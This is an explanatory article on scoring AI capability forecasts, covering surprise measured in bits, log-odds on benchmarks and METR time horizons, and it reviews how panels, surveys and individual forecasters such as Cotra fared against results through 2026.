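# Using capability surprises to recalibrate forecasts of AI risk

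## What is a capability surprise, and how is its size measured?

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, by what date and with what consequences. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what tests show their systems can do. A developer that forecasts a dangerous ability in five years will therefore prepare differently from one that forecasts it for next spring.

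A capability surprise is an AI result that a stated forecast had given a low probability. For example, in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, reports that superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. "Surprise" on its own usually means a result better or earlier than forecast, but an ability that forecasters thought nearly certain and that fails to arrive on time is also a surprise.

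Recalibrating after a capability surprise means revising the next forecast, the method behind it, an estimate of danger, or a company's plans. How much revision is reasonable depends partly on the size of the surprise, which has a definite value only if the forecaster wrote down probabilities.

### Forecasts as distributions

Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts that the best AI system will score about 65% on a certain coding test by the end of December. This is a point prediction. If the best system then scores 88%, the forecaster was wrong by 23 percentage points. We can't measure anything beyond that error, because we don't know whether the forecaster thought a score of 88% was plausible or impossible.

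A probabilistic forecast removes the doubt. The forecaster now assigns a probability to each band of scores: 10% to scores below 50, 25% to 50–60, 30% to 60–70, 20% to 70–80, 10% to 80–90 and 5% to anything higher. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, half of it lies below 65, which is the median. A tenth lies below 50 and a tenth above 85, so the forecaster's 80% interval runs from 50 to 85, and the result of 88 falls outside it.

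The outcome percentile makes this exact. It is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the value that occurred, here 85% for the bands up to 80 plus eight-tenths of the next band, or 93%. A second forecaster with the same median but an 80% interval of 60 to 70 would have missed by the same 23 points and had a far larger surprise. (When the question concerns a date, the direction flips, and an ability that arrives early produces a low percentile.)

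A single result at the 93rd percentile proves little about a forecaster, since even a flawless one will see a result at least that high 7% of the time. A forecaster is calibrated if events occur as often as their stated probabilities imply, and checking this takes many questions. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. *Forecasting* (2020), an overview of theory and practice, describes what departures from this pattern indicate. Percentiles that cluster at both ends point to distributions that were too narrow, a cluster in the middle points to distributions that were too wide, and a lopsided pattern points to bias. If a forecaster habitually underrates AI, for example, test-score percentiles will cluster near 100. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) cautions, about forecasts in general, that errors in forecasts from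 the same date may be correlated. One strong new model can set records on ten benchmarks in a month, and the ten high percentiles that result are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### Scores, and surprise in bits

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

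In the same invented forecast, the forecaster gave a 15% probability that the best score would reach 80%, and it did. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Here it is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72; if the best score had stayed below 80%, it would have been 0.15² = 0.02. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which here is about −2.74 in base 2. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reverses the sign of the log score, so that a lower number is better for both scores.

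Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes 15% and states 15% expects a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225, or 0.128. Stating 5% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.138, and stating 30% raises it to 0.150. A plain tally of right and wrong calls gives no incentive to be this precise because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it cannot separate two forecasts on the same side of the cut-off. It would count both the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% as a wrong "no".

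The size of a surprise in bits is the base-2 log score with its sign reversed. A fair coin landing heads is a one-bit surprise, two heads in a row is a two-bit surprise, and each further bit halves the probability.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |

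The Olympiad result was therefore a surprise of about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters, between that of five and six heads in a row from a fair coin, and about 3.5 bits for the experts. The difference is 1.9 bits because the experts had given the outcome 3.7 times as much probability.

In the lower rows, a forecast of 2.3% is 23 times as high as one of 0.1%, yet their Brier scores barely differ, while their log scores differ widely. Seismologists face the same problem with rare events, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) concludes that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Confidently dismissing a hazardous AI ability is dangerous, which favours the log score. However, a single forecast of zero for something that then happens earns an infinite penalty under the log score. Of the two big public forecasting sites, Good Judgment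 Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

The number of bits depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. The invented result of 88% carries 2.7 bits if the forecast was for "80% or more", 3.3 if it was for "between 80% and 90%", and 6.6 if it was for the exact score to the nearest point. Bits can therefore be compared fairly only between questions with similar divisions. An uncertain forecaster should also expect some bits on average. A forecaster at 50% gets one bit whatever happens, even though neither outcome would be a surprise. It is more useful to compare the bits from a result with the average that the forecaster should have expected, which was 0.6 bits for the 15% forecast and less than 0.2 for the 2.3% one.

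### Benchmarks and the log-odds scale

Most capability forecasts concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. As systems improve, scores tend to trace an S-curve. They sit near zero while almost every task is too hard, climb quickly as ability passes through the range of difficulties in the test, and flatten when few failures remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

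score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them place all of them on one scale, including models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

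Because scores follow this curve, a forecaster who extrapolates from raw scores can be surprised even when ability grows steadily. Suppose α is 1 and ability grows by one unit a year. Yearly scores might then be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to equal the last would predict 19% after seeing 5% and 12%, but the actual score is 27%. Three years later, the same forecaster would predict 96% after seeing 50% and 73%, but the actual score is 88%. The first error could be mistaken for acceleration and the second for a slowdown.

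Converting scores to log-odds straightens the curve. The log-odds of a score *s* are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and in the example they rise by one each year. On this scale, the hypothetical miss, a result of 88% against a median forecast of 65%, is 1.37. If the median forecast had been 95%, a result of 98.7%, less than four percentage points higher, would have been an equally large miss. Forecasters who compare misses in percentage points will overrate those in the middle of the scale and overlook those near the top.

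The correction has limits. Guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%, so Ho and colleagues allow that the true curve may have bounds other than 0% and 100%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that questions far below the frontier no longer distinguish between systems, so near the ceiling only the few hardest questions do. Early results on a very hard test are also a poor guide to when scores will start to climb. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the models in their data were still on the flat, low end of the curve.

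### Time horizon

Benchmark scores have no natural unit. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, proposed one in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues: the working time of skilled people. The team timed professionals on software tasks and set AI systems the same work. The shortest tasks took seconds, such as spotting which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. For each system the team then fitted a curve,

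probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When *t* equals *h* the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. With a factor of five, a system whose 50% horizon is one hour would complete 12-minute tasks four times in five and five-hour tasks one time in five.

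A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system takes to do them. Systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of capable people new to the project. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizon is also a statistical estimate, which better modelling can shift.

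The horizon has grown almost exponentially, so forecasters describe its growth by a doubling time. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The estimate depends on the period and the tasks. With a larger task set, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

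Misses on this measure are best counted in doublings, because converting them to time depends on the assumed pace. If the median forecast was four hours and the result is 16, the forecast was two doublings too low. That means the ability came nearly 14 months early at the 207-day doubling pace, but less than nine months early at the 131-day pace.

### Level, growth and harm

A surprising result shows what a particular system can do now, but not necessarily how fast capabilities are growing. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to have a horizon of four hours, based on a seven-month doubling time, and it turns out to have eight. If this was a one-off jump and the old pace resumes, the horizon a year later will be twice the original forecast. If the doubling time has fallen to three and a half months, it will be more than six times the original forecast. The eight-hour result alone can't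 distinguish these cases. When o3 landed well above their long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues said only that growth may have quickened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which used several measures and more models, finds a clear acceleration around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

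A risk forecast is a probability that AI causes a specified harm by a specified date, and people who broadly share a view of what AI can do may still disagree enormously about that probability. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. Whether an ability leads to catastrophe depends on questions that no benchmark settles, including who gets to use the system, what they want from it, and whether the safeguards hold. The 5.4 bits of the Olympiad result therefore measure a failure to foresee mathematical ability and should not be counted as 5.4 bits of evidence for catastrophe.

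The two kinds of forecast also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A forecast resolves when its question is settled against what happened, under rules fixed in advance. Most capability forecasts resolve within months or a few years. A forecast about 2100 won't have an outcome percentile in time to be useful, so the people who hold it have to learn from indirect evidence.

### Who makes the forecasts

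Some forecasts come from organised panels. The 2022 tournament that produced the Olympiad figures had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), who worked on their answers for four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Others come from public sites such as Metaculus, which collect probabilities from anyone who signs up.

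Research groups that measure AI often extend their own trend lines. Kwa and colleagues projected that systems would handle software tasks that take humans a month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Ho and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and called the forecast naive. Individual writers, people who write detailed scenarios and heads of AI companies also publish predictions, sometimes giving only a date. Readers then have to guess the forecaster's probability distribution to judge how surprised they should be.

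Simple baselines also belong on the list. These are mechanical forecasts, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues", that take almost no effort to produce. If a panel of experts cannot beat them, its judgement has added little, however good its score looks on its own.

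## How accurate have tournaments, surveys and expert panels been?

Groups have made formal forecasts of AI since at least 2016, and we can now compare many of them with what happened. Some groups looked a few weeks ahead and others several decades, so we can't directly compare the sizes of their errors.

### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The forecasters underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters again underestimated progress in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts had expected even less than the forecasters.

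The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger, with 169 participants. They went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI.

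Four of the AI results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* stand out. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome and the equivalent surprise in bits. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
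| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a miss, and their 25% for MMLU was a mild one. The same few language models pushed up all three benchmark scores, so the three misses are not independent.

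It is tempting to conclude that the experts understood AI better. The climate questions suggest another explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. That brought them closer to the truth on AI and took them further from it on climate. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Nor did accuracy on these questions go with any particular view of existential risk.)

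Individual participants also failed to beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and a continued trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend. Participants did forecast better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

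This result covers every subject in the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes it partly to the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecast beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. Forecasters therefore added information about AI, though less than they did on other topics, but the AI questions may have been harder.

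### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Starting in December 2024, AI Digest, which explains AI progress to a general audience, asked its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the group as young and worried. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Because the respondents were inclined to expect fast progress, their overestimates are as interesting as their underestimates.

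The table compares their median forecasts with the results. Where it gives two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores came out while people were still answering.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues in Python | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
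| Cybench: hacking problems from professional contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday jobs done on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% chance of medium | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level | Medium | 30% chance of high | Yes |
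| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | Low | 65% chance of medium | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Medium | 40% chance of high | None: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

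The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the true frontier may have been somewhat higher. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, which is approximately the maximum possible. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted that by the spring a model with a 32-hour budget had passed the median human expert.

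The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast from people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Scores rose almost twice as far on the log-odds scale as the median forecaster expected. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects two causes. Many forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny.

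On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the median forecast was too high. Starting from 71.7%, scores made about half the log-odds gain it implied. The forecasters' arguments were reasonable: coding suits models trained to reason step by step, companies work hard on this particular benchmark, and scores usually climb fast in the middle of the S-curve. Flaws in the test don't seem to explain the shortfall either, since an estimated 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI advises that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of this overshoot. That seems right for a single miss of about half a unit of log-odds, but the same advice has to apply to OSWorld, where the median was too low by almost exactly the same amount.

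The risk-level questions were about which levels OpenAI would assign under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecast was on the right side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy but not for weapons, where many forecasters doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training. Still, an event that happens after being given a 30% chance is a surprise of only 1.7 bits. A company's classification is also an imperfect measure of what its models can do, and a higher level does not mean that anyone has been harmed.

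Forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly a factor of two, partly because the question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasters overestimated the growth in public concern. The median forecaster expected it to rise roughly fivefold, but it rose by closer to half.

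About two in five respondents also gave 80% intervals. Between 70% (Cybench) and 87% (SWE-bench Verified) of the benchmark intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. For revenue, 58% did. Because everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, these percentages are weaker evidence about calibration than a record over many questions would be. Still, most people who gave intervals had allowed for the Cybench score, even though their central estimates were usually too low.

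### The expert panel and the results of 2026

AI Digest's respondents volunteered, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, recruits the kind of people governments consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the panel stays largely the same from month to month, researchers can track how individuals change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help separate real updating from noise.

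For many numerical questions, each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile and explains the forecast in writing. These questions also come with rules, set in advance, for who will resolve them and what happens if the data become unavailable. Murphy and colleagues find that about half the variation in forecasts comes from individual panelists' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between panelists. The median expert can therefore be badly wrong even when a sizeable minority forecast well.

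One of the first questions was about FrontierMath. When the panelists answered in the summer of 2025, the best score available to them was 19%. The table shows the median expert's forecast at each percentile. The 2025 result comes from Epoch AI, and the 2026 result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is himself a LEAP panelist.

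| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was high but unremarkable, at roughly the median expert's 75th percentile. Nine months later, the best score had passed the 75th percentile for the end of 2030. The public had expected even less, with medians of 38% for 2027 and 50% for 2030. Among the experts, 23% had forecast a score of at least 90% by 2030, but even their forecasts still had more than four years left.

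Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the test's makers corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Under its rules, LEAP scores models on the April 2025 version if the problems change. If the answer key for that version had some wrong answers, the official result could be below 94%.

LEAP's coding forecast went out of date faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

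The conclusion is probably correct, but the evidence is thin. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had covered three different problems. With so few problems, the median for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers and the median for 2030 to five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. (Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would make the miss much larger.)

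In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, this increase was almost nine-tenths of what experts had expected by the end of the year, and it came within three weeks of the survey's opening.

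The median expert also gave an even chance that this horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the level METR reported in May. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, which is slower than recent growth. Even at that pace, models would reach eight hours in early 2027.

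LEAP did better on the use of AI at work. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, with a 75th percentile of 6%. According to Todd, the outcome was 5.7%, which was again on the high side but within the range that experts thought plausible.

### Researchers' dates for milestones

The oldest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers after ChatGPT appeared and found them strikingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date, and six had come later or were overdue. The median for writing a high-school history essay was 2023, the year in which Alexander counts it as achieved. Only one outcome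 fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and 740 researchers, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones before their median dates. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT, launched three months after the survey, achieved five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away.

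To explain why the same kind of people did so well in 2016 and so badly six years later, Alexander suggests that many of them never had a detailed model of progress and named a number of years that sounded right: a few for easy tasks, five to ten for middling ones, and about fifty for hard ones. Naming the same number of years in both surveys would have moved the predicted dates six years later, and the typical milestone date moved by three. The answers also depended on wording. In 2016, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked instead about automating every occupation.

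The 2016 record also looks better than it should because of when Alexander graded it. By then, AI could already have missed a milestone with a median date of 2020, but a median of 2066 could only be shown wrong if AI had reached the milestone decades early. The researchers' median date for proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066 (2037 in the 2022 survey). By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the 2016 median was about forty years too late.

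In December 2024 the survey reached more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. Only one had been solved by mid-2025. According to Todd, AI solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

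A median date doesn't show how much probability the researchers had placed on 2026. LEAP's forecasts are more informative. In 2025, after AI had reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An event given a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits of surprise if it happens, less than the 5.4 bits that the Olympiad result carried for the superforecasters. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 20% chance for the 2027 date, and a tenth gave more than 44%.

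Panelists who gave low numbers made two kinds of argument, one about AI's ability and one about the prize procedure. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current systems could apply known techniques but not do deeply creative work, and others thought that progress would need entirely new kinds of AI. On procedure, the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so some panelists thought the early dates nearly impossible however capable AI became. LEAP's question resolves "no" unless there is a credible report from the Institute that someone has found a solution. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so the question for 2027 could still resolve "no". That would reward people who correctly expected a slow procedure, even if they underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

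### Who missed by most

Measured in years, the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys made the largest errors. They knew the field but hadn't been chosen for forecasting skill, and they were answering questions about dates decades away. Todd judges that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The public's forecasts were indeed the lowest on most of the questions above. The evidence against superforecasters comes more from the 2022 tournament than from LEAP, where they have mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly faster growth in the time horizon.

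Two groups' forecasts can be compared fairly only if they cover the same quantity and date, as they do for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. AI Digest's volunteers forecast 40%, LEAP's experts 31% and LEAP's public panel 27%. The actual score was 40.7%. The volunteers were closest even though they answered about half a year earlier. The most likely reason is that many of them had seen a starting score of 24%, from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas LEAP showed its panelists Epoch AI's figure of 19%. If LEAP's experts had started from 24% and forecast the same gain in log-odds, their forecast would have been 38%.

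The most extreme surprises were in mathematics, including the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems. Forecasts of coding and cybersecurity scores were more often too low than too high, with SWE-bench Verified the main exception. Whether an outcome depended on technology or on society made less difference than one might expect. Revenue, which depends on customers, exceeded the forecasts of AI Digest's respondents in 2025 and then those of LEAP's superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But the public worried about technology less than AI Digest's respondents predicted, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

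## How accurate have individual forecasters, scenarios and company leaders been?

A panel's median forecast doesn't show the reasoning behind it. But people who forecast under their own names usually explain each number and revisit it later, so we can see when and why they abandoned a forecast.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, answered AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 and reviewed her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated AI performance on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also far underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She then published forecasts for 31 December 2026.

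One of Cotra's forecasts was for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by then. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that rate would give somewhat under 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

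Cotra gave up this forecast within two months. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach her median, and ten months of the year remained. In early March she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her new guess was over 100 hours, slightly more than two doublings above the old one.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra also looked at the 19 tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. We may never get a clear answer to the original question, since Cotra warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure a time horizon of even 24 hours.

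She had also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI was about 80% likely to be able to do by the end of the year and five that it was about 20% likely to be able to do. In August she graded them on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
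| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Disputed |

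Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She judged progress to be well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in both kinds of game task, and roughly on track in planning and video.

The number of successes alone is weaker evidence than that. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so she should have expected three successes if they were spread evenly through the year. The table shows two definite successes, one probable and one disputed. Her estimate of 30% to 50% therefore depends on how far ahead she thinks mathematics is and how close the unfinished tasks are. The Olympiad takes place in July, so AI's success there couldn't have come early, however fast AI improved.

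The dispute over the journal paper is about writing. In the preceding months AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. But several readers doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to publish it. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considers the prediction beaten in spirit. (She did not automatically raise her probabilities of more extreme outcomes.)

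She overestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and underestimated the time horizon in 2026, so lowering all her technical forecasts after the first error would have made the second larger. She was probably too cautious about revenue in both years. Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion a year by December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already passed $100 billion by July.

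### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo already had a reputation for an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that piece as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed it. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped to write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.)

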